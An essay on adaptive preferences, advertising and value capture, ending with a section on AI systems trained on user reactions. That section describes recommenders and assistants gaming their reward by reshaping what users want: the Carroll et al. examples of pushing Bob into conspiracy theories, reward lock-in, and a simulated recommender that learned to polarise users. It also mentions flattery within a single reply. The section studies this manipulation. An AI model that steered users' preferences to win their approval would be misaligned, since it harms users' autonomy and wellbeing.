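Jon Elster named adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book titled after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, says they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster was arguing against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his lack of interest hardly justifies keeping them from him.

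The fox's ends haven't strictly changed, because he still likes ripe grapes and has only persuaded himself that these aren't ripe. Elster opens the chapter by quoting Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about its object. Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that this kind of adaptation leaves a person with preferences that don't cohere. Suppose Mara tells herself that nursing never mattered because patients forget their nurses within a week. If she still thinks that looking after sick people is among the best things anyone can do, she is in the fox's position, and her contempt for her old job depends on a belief she adopted because it was comforting.

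Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately shapes her wants to fit what she can have, which he calls character planning. Mara would be doing this if she accepted that nursing was over, resolved to give the videos a fair try, and looked for something in them worth caring about. Elster thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy and the fox's change is not. The difference is hard to state because in both cases wants change to fit beliefs about what is possible.

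Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of the distinction in Elster's book and rejects them all. Elster calls the fox's adaptation a purely causal process, but a planner's efforts have causes too. He also says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but most preferences form unconsciously, including ones that don't threaten autonomy, such as wanting lunch. Finally, Elster says that a drive shapes the fox's preferences, whereas the planner's own higher-order preferences shape hers. This is close to the approval test, and Colburn thinks it has the same problems. Part of the trouble is that Elster never defines autonomy. He treats it as what remains after we set aside desires produced by suspect mechanisms, which doesn't help us decide which mechanisms are suspect.

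Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. If the fox recognised that he finds the grapes sour because they are out of reach, he would stop finding them sour. A planner, by contrast, knows why she is changing. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposed that preferences in general are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation. This rules out far less than the view that hidden influence is always manipulative. Mara's horror of debt counts as authentic, because she could learn that she got it from her mother and be just as horrified.

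Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. The objection has some force. A man might love his wife partly because her laugh resembles his late mother's, and the charm might fade once he knew this. It would be harsh to conclude that his devotion had never been his own. The fox is worse off because learning why he thinks the grapes are sour would also show him that he has no grounds for thinking so. Covertness seems to matter most when it hides a mistake that the person would want to correct.

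Mara takes the video work because she needs the money, gets better at it, and eventually notices that she would miss it. Most people in her position probably change in this way, without deceiving themselves or planning their characters. She can admit that she would never have tried the work if the hospital had stayed open. People say the same about the towns they live in and the people they married. If a shortage of alternatives were enough to make an end someone else's, hardly anyone's attachments would be their own.

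### The deferential wife

Adaptation is harder to accept when the options were narrow from the start. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a woman devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, and she considers the friendships she leaves behind unimportant. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She readily agrees that women are as able as men, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well.

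Hill thought the deferential wife lacked proper self-respect because she either fails to understand her moral rights or doesn't value them properly. He allowed that someone who did understand them could still give way for a good reason without being servile. Later philosophers made her a test case for autonomy because she seems to pass many of the usual tests for it. Unlike the fox, she may never have given up anything she wanted, since her upbringing may have taught her what a good wife wants before she had any competing ambitions. If someone pointed this out, she might agree and feel grateful to her parents, so it isn't obvious that the influence is covert in Colburn's sense.

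Marilyn Friedman's version, which Colburn discusses, is a problem for the approval test in particular. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly desires not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order desire to be rid of such disobedient feelings. On a simple approval test, her dislike of washing up is alien to her, like the unwilling addict's craving, so she would be more autonomous if she overcame it. Friedman thinks the opposite may be true, because the dislike could be the one part of her outlook that her upbringing did not shape.

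Natalie Stoljar has argued that cases like these require a theory of autonomy that restricts what a person can autonomously want, since someone guided by oppressive norms of femininity can meet every procedural test. Westlund's requirement is less demanding. The woman must be ready to answer for herself when other people question her commitments. A wife who treats the challenge as addressed to her and can defend her devotion may be governing herself, even if her critics are dismayed, but one who can only repeat what her husband would say is not. An advantage of this requirement is that it allows the monk to be autonomous while following his abbot, though it is less useful for someone who has never met anyone who would question her commitments.

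In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue that governments shouldn't measure how well people are doing by asking whether they are satisfied. In her view, governments should instead secure a list of basic capabilities for everyone, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. Her examples were women in India whose expectations had shrunk to fit their circumstances. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband, regarding the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln where only men could move up to better-paid work, and didn't protest because she thought that was how things were. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh didn't think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme told them about nutrition.

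Her examples vary in how much they show about ends. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked information about their health, and presumably had always wanted to be well. Vasanti minded the violence but didn't think she could expect anything else. Both cases show why satisfaction is a poor measure of justice, but neither clearly involves a woman whose ultimate aims were not her own.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against treating deprived people as though they lacked autonomy, because aid workers and officials may then feel entitled to overrule them. Apparent self-denial is often a bargain. A woman who eats last and least may do so to keep the goodwill of in-laws on whom she and her children depend, and she may have thought about this more carefully than a visitor who pities her. Eating last is then a means rather than an end. Anyone who offers her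 lessons in self-esteem has misunderstood her problem, which is that she has no other way to keep her home.

Khader defines inappropriately adaptive preferences without mentioning autonomy. Roughly, they are preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect her to give up in better ones. The remedy is to improve the conditions, with her help, and see what she wants then. This avoids the insult of telling her she lacks autonomy, and it also seems the best way to find out whether her preference is autonomous. While a woman has only one option, it is very hard to tell whether she cares about it for its own sake or is making the best of it.

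Narrow options limit people's agency. They make people's ends less their own mainly when they also deprive people of the means to question those ends, such as schooling, their own money, or acquaintances who live differently. Mara lost a job she loved, but she could compare the new one with thirty-odd years of other experience. A girl raised to be a deferential wife may have nothing to compare her future with, which is a much better reason to doubt that her ambition is her own.

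### Whether advertising creates wants

Companies spend heavily to make people want things. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that in rich societies, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, which he called the dependence effect. Some of these wants come from emulation, when people want what their neighbours have bought, and some from advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. The man would have every reason to be grateful for a factory that made shirts. But if the effort to supply him also stirred up the demons, he might wonder whether he would do better to get rid of them than to get more shirts.

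Galbraith criticized the economic argument that more production must be good because it satisfies more wants. Satisfying wants is a much weaker justification for production if the wants wouldn't exist without it. He added that a person's wants are urgent only if they originate with that person.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that almost no wants meet that condition. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. Writers and publishers create the desire for literature along with the books that satisfy it, but it doesn't follow that literature is unimportant. Hayek also denied that any producer determines what consumers want. Competing producers, friends and teachers each contribute a little to the culture in which people form their tastes.

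Hayek was right that people learn most of their wants from others, and the regress of unchosen motives supports him. If wants had to be original, the cellist inspired by his teacher would fail the test along with the man in the silk shirt. But Hayek's argument doesn't show that all ways of teaching people to want things are equally good. A publisher who makes someone a lifelong reader also gives her a way to find out whether reading is worth her time. Galbraith could drop the demand for originality and still ask whether advertising gives people a comparable way to judge what it teaches them to want.

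The philosopher Robert Arrington took up that question in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 1982). He conceded that advertising can control behaviour or create desires that aren't truly the consumer's, but denied that it often does. Most advertising, he argued, attaches a product to a desire that people already have. A man who buys dye for his grey hair wants to look younger, and has only learned of a way to do so from the advertisement. If he doesn't disown his desire for the dye on reflection, there is no good reason to say it isn't his. For Arrington, an advertiser controls a customer only if the advertiser intends the customer to act in a certain way, that intention is effective, and the advertiser also intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions for the act are met. Advertisers usually hope to find enough customers who are already inclined to buy,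 and leave the rest alone.

Roger Crisp answered in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987) that persuasive advertising does override autonomy, because it removes the possibility of a decision. He was concerned with advertisements that work on people without their knowledge, for instance by linking a product to a wish for power that the buyer doesn't realise is influencing him. The buyer may approve of wanting the product, but he has not approved of wanting it for that reason, and he might well reject that reason if he understood the connection. The economist Philip Nelson argued that consumers do well to respond to advertising even when it moves them irrationally, since the most heavily advertised brands tend to be the better buys. Crisp rejected this argument, because getting a good deal doesn't show that someone decided for himself.

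Crisp better explains what would be wrong, though Arrington probably has the better account of how often it happens. Arrington relies on the person's approval, which carries weight only to the extent that she understands what she is approving. But the fantasy in many advertisements is obvious. A buyer of expensive perfume usually knows that it won't take her to Paris, and may enjoy the suggestion anyway.

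In *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising* (1997), Michael J. Phillips reviewed the research on advertising's effects and argued that critics greatly overestimate them. He found little evidence that manipulative advertising makes people consume much more overall. It more clearly affects which brand they choose, though it often fails at that too. Phillips accepted that such advertising would be a serious moral problem if it worked as well as its critics suppose.

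His evidence counts strongly against the view that advertising controls consumers, but it concerns only purchases. Suppose Mara already wants an audience and sees advertisements for microphones, ring lights and a course for nurses who want to go viral. These advertisements affect which means she buys. A decade of advertisements in which attractive people are always being looked at might also have helped to make an audience seem worth wanting, and sales figures would not reveal this. Critics cannot assume that this happened, though, and it is hard to test because few people in otherwise similar circumstances have grown up without advertising. It is fair to conclude that most single advertisements change what someone buys without changing her ends.

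### When a score becomes the goal

Mara's follower count never tries to persuade her of anything. She posted a clip for fun, liked explaining medicine to people who had been afraid to ask, and glanced at the number now and then. A year later she plans her week around it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives this kind of change its name and divides it into three steps:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
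2. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life.

Nguyen opens with the example of a holiday that a relative of his took with two friends, John and Shelley, who wore step-counting Fitbits. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that the step count swayed them because it was clear and always available, while their Fitbits didn't measure the pleasure of a long dinner. He suspects they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

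The third step can happen without the person noticing any change in what she believes. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say throughout his career that he values truth and wisdom, but come to judge his papers by their citations and the journal's rank, and write the next one accordingly. Mara could likewise insist that she wants to help people understand their bodies. But if she has stopped making clips about bowel screening because they lost her followers, her follower count now determines what "helping people" means in practice.

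Nguyen's best-documented case comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, students compared schools by visiting them, talking to people and reading about their missions. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, some concentrated on scholarship, and others served disadvantaged communities nearby. Choosing among them pushed students to ask what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that once the rankings appeared, they dominated most students' choices. Most schools gave up distinctive missions that the formula didn't reward. Nguyen recounts, in a passage quoted in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld 2026), that some schools began encouraging people unlikely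 to get in to apply, so they could reject more applicants.

The administrators' behaviour doesn't prove that their values changed, because a school that slipped in the rankings lost donations and applicants. Some students also had practical reasons to care, since employers look at the rankings. Nguyen reports that most students nevertheless seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake and assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school. Online discussions aren't enough to fully separate the two motives. Nguyen's cleaner example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about climbing the list, although doing so brought no material reward.

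Nguyen describes value capture as outsourcing. People ordinarily work out what they value by living with a goal for a while and noticing how it suits them, an account he takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. So he started looking for elegant routes and trying to climb them with as much control as possible, and he came home happy. A captured climber would have kept the scale and put up with the misery. She would have outsourced the decision about what counts as climbing well, in return for a standard that takes little time or effort to adopt and is the same for everyone.

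The people who design a metric needn't mean any harm. Large institutions need information that they can add up and pass between offices that know little about each other. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter, in which English landholders once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but it doesn't show whether a family could live on the land. A follower count is similar, because a patient whom Mara talked into seeing a doctor and a stranger who tapped a button by accident each add one to it.

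A better metric therefore won't solve the problem, since a number tailored to Mara couldn't be used to compare her with anyone else. Nguyen likens the arrangement to a phone's licence agreement, because Mara can accept or reject the platform's way of counting but can't negotiate the details. By contrast, the friend who taught him to love jazz hoped that he would eventually hear it in his own way, and would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers exactly ten years later. Both values came from outside, but he could alter only his taste in jazz.

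A person can use a score without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop may aim at a daily number of steps because it is easy to remember. If she checks every few months whether she feels any better, and changes the target when she doesn't, she is still pursuing the richer aim. A student who hopes to reform immigration law can consider school rankings because a prestigious degree brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well. Nguyen makes the same distinction about audiences in *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his work. He contrasts someone who wants the most subscribers with someone who wants to communicate, needs some subscribers to do so, and is willing to trade one off against the other.

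People may adopt a score as a tool and later lose sight of its purpose. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. He told Science Friday that he noticed a similar "drift" in himself with dieting, climbing and philosophy. This happens partly because a number is easier to take in than a vague sense of having done well, and people tend to trust what they can take in easily. Another reason is that clear goals are a relief. Mara can't easily tell whether she was a good nurse this year, or explain it to her sister, but they both understand what it means to have 50,000 followers.

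In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why the same clarity is delightful in games. Players also take their goal from the game and pursue it wholeheartedly, but they can stop at the end of the evening. They often adopt the goal only for the sake of the struggle, as people do at charades. A grade or a performance target has no such boundary, and someone who quits may lose her livelihood. Nguyen also describes a loop he calls value collapse, which is the part of his account that bears most directly on autonomy. According to a review in Public Discourse (2026), a person with simplified values notices and explores less of the world, so she has fewer of the experiences that might have shown her what she was missing. If Mara no longer spends time with anyone she has helped, she has lost her main source of evidence that the count leaves something out.

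Critics of the book mostly accept the danger and ask for more attention to particular cases. The reviewer in Public Discourse wanted more on digital technology, where many readers will meet the problem. Henderson, in *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, points out that mechanical scores have good uses outside games. He and his wife looked at figures on maternal health and infant mortality when choosing a hospital for their child's birth. Nguyen can agree, since they used the numbers for a purpose of their own. He also grants that some targets, such as vaccination rates, are worth pursuing in a form that everyone can count.

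### Capture by consent

Value capture is often voluntary, so it is hard to assess with tests designed around hidden or forced change. People buy step counters because they know that tracking their steps will get them to walk more. Suppose Mara had similarly pinned her follower count to the fridge, hoping to make herself post more often. The influence isn't covert, since she arranged it herself. She understands what the platform intends and doesn't repudiate it, so she isn't subject to a foreign will on Garnett's account. Mele's condition for excusing a manipulated agent doesn't apply to someone who agreed to the change. A year later she approves of caring about the count, but she may have acquired an end that she would not have chosen and now seldom examines.

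Nguyen insists that value capture is harmful even when people consent to it. Captured values fit people badly because nobody adjusted them to the person who lives by them. He is less sure how to explain the harm in terms of autonomy. The published abstract describes value capture as outsourcing "a core process of our autonomy and self-governance", but in a note to the article he admits that he is more undecided about the explanation based on autonomy than about any other. He relied on it in an earlier draft and gave it up after reading feminist work on how much even autonomous people owe to others. That work left him unsure how to say what capture violates without also condemning ordinary social influence. In the finished article, he argues instead that shaping one's own values is useful because it produces values that suit one's life.

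Michael Ridge thinks that a badly fitting value is sometimes what a person needs. In *The Value of Value Capture* (2021), he imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner and would ideally drink in moderation, but who has a history of binges and a high risk of alcoholism. Any single drink is very unlikely to ruin her, so it is reasonable each time to have one, but if she reasons this way often enough, she will probably become an alcoholic. She would do better to become convinced that she must never drink, even though this is too simple to be true. An app that counts her sober days to the minute and awards her a chip at each milestone might keep her convinced. Cigarettes pose the same problem, since smoking forty a day for life does a great deal of harm even though each one does almost none.

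Ridge distinguishes values that are wrong because they are inaccurate from values that are wrong because living by them makes a person's life worse. He argues that Nguyen infers the second kind of wrongness too quickly from the first. Ridge admits that the details matter, since there is some evidence that people who believe one drink means disaster go on to binge after a single lapse. Nguyen doesn't discuss Ridge in the 2024 article, but says that capture is not always wrong and that its drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting. This allows for the drinker's case, but it doesn't explain why she benefits from being unable to keep revising her values, when the argument for tailoring treats constant revision as the way to a good life.

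A plausible explanation is that the drinker has given up control over one narrow question to protect nearly everything else she cares about. Her career, her family and her ability to think clearly depend on the rule, and if she reviewed it on a sober afternoon, she would renew it for reasons unrelated to chips. Capture may therefore increase her autonomy overall. Nguyen himself recommends "value federalism", or keeping standardised goals to the parts of life where they are useful. The drinker's rule is confined in this way, whereas Mara's count, which began as encouragement to post, now affects how she spends her evenings, whom she sees and which patients' questions she thinks worth answering.

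She also consented to less than it seems. She agreed to a way of motivating herself to do something she already enjoyed, but not to stop caring about it. If somebody had told her this would happen when she pinned up the number, she might have refused. Her consent at the beginning is good evidence that nobody wronged her, but to find out whether the end is her own, we would have to know whether she can still judge the count by some other standard.

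Although the woman whose hospital closed agreed to nothing, her new ambition may be more securely her own than the other Mara's. The closure removed an option but didn't influence what she came to think of the one that remained. The follower count gave the other Mara a new standard for comparing her options, though it removed none of them. Suppose the hospital reopens and offers both women their old jobs. The first can compare a year of making videos with what she remembers of the ward, and may decide either way. The second may start by working out how many followers she would lose if she went back to night shifts.

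## Why a system trained to please its users may change what they want

Unlike the follower count that Mara organized her week around, the software behind feeds and chatbots adjusts to people, because its developers often train it on users' reactions. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a program tries out actions and receives a score for the results, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score comes from users' clicks, viewing time or ratings, the developers usually hope the program will get better at giving people what they want.

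A program can also raise its score by changing what people want. Suppose an app earns a point every evening that Mara says she was glad she opened it. She most wants a ward with enough nurses, and the app can do very little about that. But if a few weeks of clips about nurses who quit leave her wanting an audience, the app can please her every evening with filming tips. Training rewards the app equally whether it earns a point by serving the want she had or by replacing it with an easier one. This only requires that the program's actions affect what Mara wants and that training gives it credit for how she reacts later. The program needs no concept of a want, and nobody at the company needs to have thought of the strategy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry about recommender systems in *Human Compatible* (2019).

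### Scores that depend on who is judging

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of the incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system's task is to maximize the total score over a number of steps called the horizon. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that the person it represents always wants the same things.

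Carroll and colleagues replaced the single reward function with a family of reward functions, R<sub>θ</sub>, one for each state of mind θ that the person might be in. Their transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next state of the world, s′, and the next state of mind, θ′, given the current ones and the action *a*. An action can therefore change both the situation and the person who will judge it. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Because θ covers anything that affects a person's judgements, including beliefs and emotions, a change in θ is not necessarily a change in their ends.

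The model doesn't specify which of a person's states of mind to use for scoring. One option is to score each step by what the person wants at that step. Scoring by clicks works roughly this way, since people click on what appeals to them at the time.

In the main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state of mind, Bob scores an exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original state of mind. Suppose that the original Bob scores being left alone at +10, which is the figure in an example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. The totals are then:

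| Number of steps | Exposing Bob every time | Leaving Bob alone every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

Over two steps, the system scores higher by leaving Bob alone. Over three or more, it scores highest by exposing him every time. The first exposure earns 110 points less than leaving him alone, but each later one earns 90 more, so two later exposures more than make up for the first. The ten exposures that earned 800 points were worth −1,000 by the standards Bob started with.

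Carroll and colleagues argue that changing the scores would not solve the problem. If the original Bob strongly objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might score the first exposure at −1,000, knowing that many more will follow. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to keep the exposures coming, the original Bob could respond, and the adjustments would never end. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, even between stages of one person's life.

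Another of their examples shows more plainly how a system can score higher by making someone easier to please. A person gives the system 5 points for leaving him alone and 0 for influencing him. Influence puts him in a more generous state of mind, in which he gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. In both states he would rather be left alone. Yet the system earns 50 points if it leaves him alone for ten steps, and 185 if it influences him for nine steps and leaves him alone on the last. Its score rises because influence makes him give higher marks for everything, including being influenced.

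### Holding people to what they first wanted

A developer might try to remove the incentive by scoring every step according to what the person wanted at the start. For example, she could ask people what they want, train a reward function on their answers, and train a system to maximise it over long conversations. This protects the original Bob, since the system now loses 100 points for every exposure, whatever he comes to think.

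But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked him. Every exposure then counts as +100 forever. If he loses interest on his own, the best policy is to convert him again and ignore his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every month may not help, because the system will have kept him wanting more. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial wishes of a client, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a system that took its instructions from Mara at nineteen would have kept protecting her modesty throughout her twenties.

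*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant closely matched to someone's past preferences will fit her less well as she and her society change. Her initial wants may also be too vague for an assistant to follow. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that in some activities people settle their aims only as they work. Someone may think that quality and cost matter equally to him, then find that the actual options all cost about the same and decide to go for quality. If Mara began with only a vague wish to explain medicine to more people, a system that scored her whole future by that wish would have to decide for itself most of what the wish meant.

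Scoring a system by what its users initially want doesn't guarantee that it will leave those wants alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

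If the assistant's score depends on Derek's initial wants, it should push him into writing poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10. If it depends on his wants at each step, the assistant should leave him alone, and he never attempts what he cared about most. If it depends on how the whole period looks given what he wants at the end, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him, apparently so that his ambition returns and he approves of the whole period.

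Derek's ambition came first, and nobody implanted it, but he formed it without knowing what a poet's life would be like for him. His later dislike of that life is better informed, which is a reason to give it weight. But if later wants always had the final say, we would also have to excuse Bob's conversion because he was satisfied afterward. We can't tell which of two sets of wants is more a person's own from the order in which he held them.

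### How far ahead to look

Training systems to look only one step ahead removes some kinds of influence, though not necessarily all. A program can't learn a twenty-step strategy if training only ever credits it with the results of the next five steps. A short horizon can also leave too little time for the gains from influence to make up for the initial loss. Exposing Bob, for example, yields a net gain only from the third step.

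Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result about long horizons. It applies when the person has two possible states of mind, the effects of actions are certain, and the person cannot return to the original state after the change. If the system can achieve a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy brings the change about when the horizon is long enough. The gain repeats at every later step, so it eventually outweighs any score the system loses while changing the person.

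Short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead gets no penalty for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which such a change removes clickbait but also lets the system discover how to form addictive habits. No horizon is safe in general, because different kinds of influence take different amounts of time to increase the system's reward.

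### Polarising simulated users

A learning program may never find a strategy that would raise its reward. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) examined whether a recommender would learn user tampering, which they define as manipulating people's opinions as part of a strategy for getting more engagement over time. In their causal diagram, recommendations affect a user's hidden interests, those interests affect later clicks, and clicks determine the reward. Wherever such a path exists and changing the interests raises the expected reward, a program could learn to tamper.

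They imagined running the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in that world. This definition makes precise the idea, defended by Pepp and colleagues, that the effect on the person helps to explain the manipulator's behaviour.

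Their experiment used five simulated users, each with starting probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A strongly left-wing user started at 40, 10 and 10 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans let these probabilities change in one way. Showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people on social media. The program made 30 recommendations to one user at a time.

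After training, the system treated left-wing users in three phases. For about the first quarter of the session it mostly showed them centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse to right-wing users. It gave the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, what he already liked. The same pattern appeared with simulated users it had never met in training.

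Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It got a similar number of clicks. Yet every time they retrained the learning program, it ended up polarising people. Avoiding tampering would therefore have lost few clicks, but the training did not reward avoiding it.

The experiment shows that a program can find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not that one does exist, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. They acknowledge that it reveals less about real platforms, which would need to be tested with experiments on real feeds. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but only the probability of a click changed in the simulation, and a person can click on more left-wing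 articles without acquiring a new end.

One remedy they consider is to model each user's interests in advance and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user does. The system would then have no direct incentive to change her. However, if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own, it would go on recommending what she used to like. Scoring by initial wants has the same problem. Carroll and others (2022) tried to get around it by estimating how simulated users' preferences would have changed without the recommender, and using that as the standard.

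### Which systems have long horizons

According to Carroll and colleagues, most recommender systems in use in 2024 chose each item for its immediate effect on engagement and similar measures, but companies were increasingly interested in reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook among the platforms that had begun to adopt it.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it predicted how long each choice would keep the user watching over the whole session. Suppose a company deploys such a system, records how long sessions last, retrains the predictor on that data and deploys it again. Carroll and colleagues argue that each round improves on the last, so that under ideal conditions the process reaches the same strategy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In practice, predictions contain errors,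 users change for other reasons, and companies rearrange the results to add variety. Nobody has established how much these complications weaken the effect.

Developers of conversational AI have usually trained their models by asking people to compare single responses, so the training horizon is one reply. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues were not aware that it was common to train on users' ratings at every turn of a conversation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) still describes existing reinforcement learning for language models as considering only people's immediate preferences. Developers do train models on long tasks such as programming, but rewarding a model for working code gives it much less incentive to change what its user wants than rewarding it for the user's approval. Even with a horizon of one reply, a model can influence the user within that reply, for example through flattery.

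Developers could adopt the kind of training in Bob's case, but it is less clear that they already use it widely. Some recent proposals would move in that direction. *Long-term Measurements* recommends collecting data on how users' preferences change over long periods, and penalizing models in training for signs of harm, such as a loss of skill. This could discourage harmful influence that present methods miss. It would also reward models for changes in their users, so someone would have to decide which changes were improvements.

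In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for models that keep learning from each user's engagement, edits and ratings. She lists value lock-in and psychological manipulation among the dangers and thinks developers can manage them by limiting personalisation. A model that learned from Mara this way would need to distinguish a lasting change in what she wants from a passing mood. It would also need to detect when it had caused the change itself, which it could not do from her ratings alone.

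### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users' wants can change. Each objective is a rule about which wants should count.

| Objective | Which wants count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at each step | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Her wants at the end, applied to every step | It pays to produce someone who will approve afterwards |
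| Initial reward | Her wants at the start | It can lock those wants in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The wants she would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on improving her natural course, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her wants at each step, provided that they develop as they would have without the system | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
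| Myopic reward | Her wants now, looking one step ahead | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All the wants she could come to have | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

Most of the eight objectives can reward influence that people would object to. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid this in the examples, but they also rule out a great deal of help. A tutor or therapist could hardly do the job if they had to leave people's wants exactly as they would otherwise have been.

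Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD (short for "unambiguously desirable") to allow good influence without having to define it. A policy passes only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no alternative improves on for one version without being worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may persuade Taylor to take up either career. Bob's two selves have no such agreement, so the system must leave him alone.

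This rule protects people from outcomes that one of their possible selves would deplore, but it doesn't protect their part in the choice. If the rule permits either career, the system may pick between them arbitrarily. The rule also doesn't restrict how the system gets Taylor to accept its pick, so a device that made Taylor wake up as a contented cook would pass as easily as a good conversation about cooking.

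People often help each other through changes of mind in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a general theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems could learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana's example has the same mathematics as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. As with Bob, if there are at least three steps, a system that scores each step by what she wants at that step should nudge her every time.

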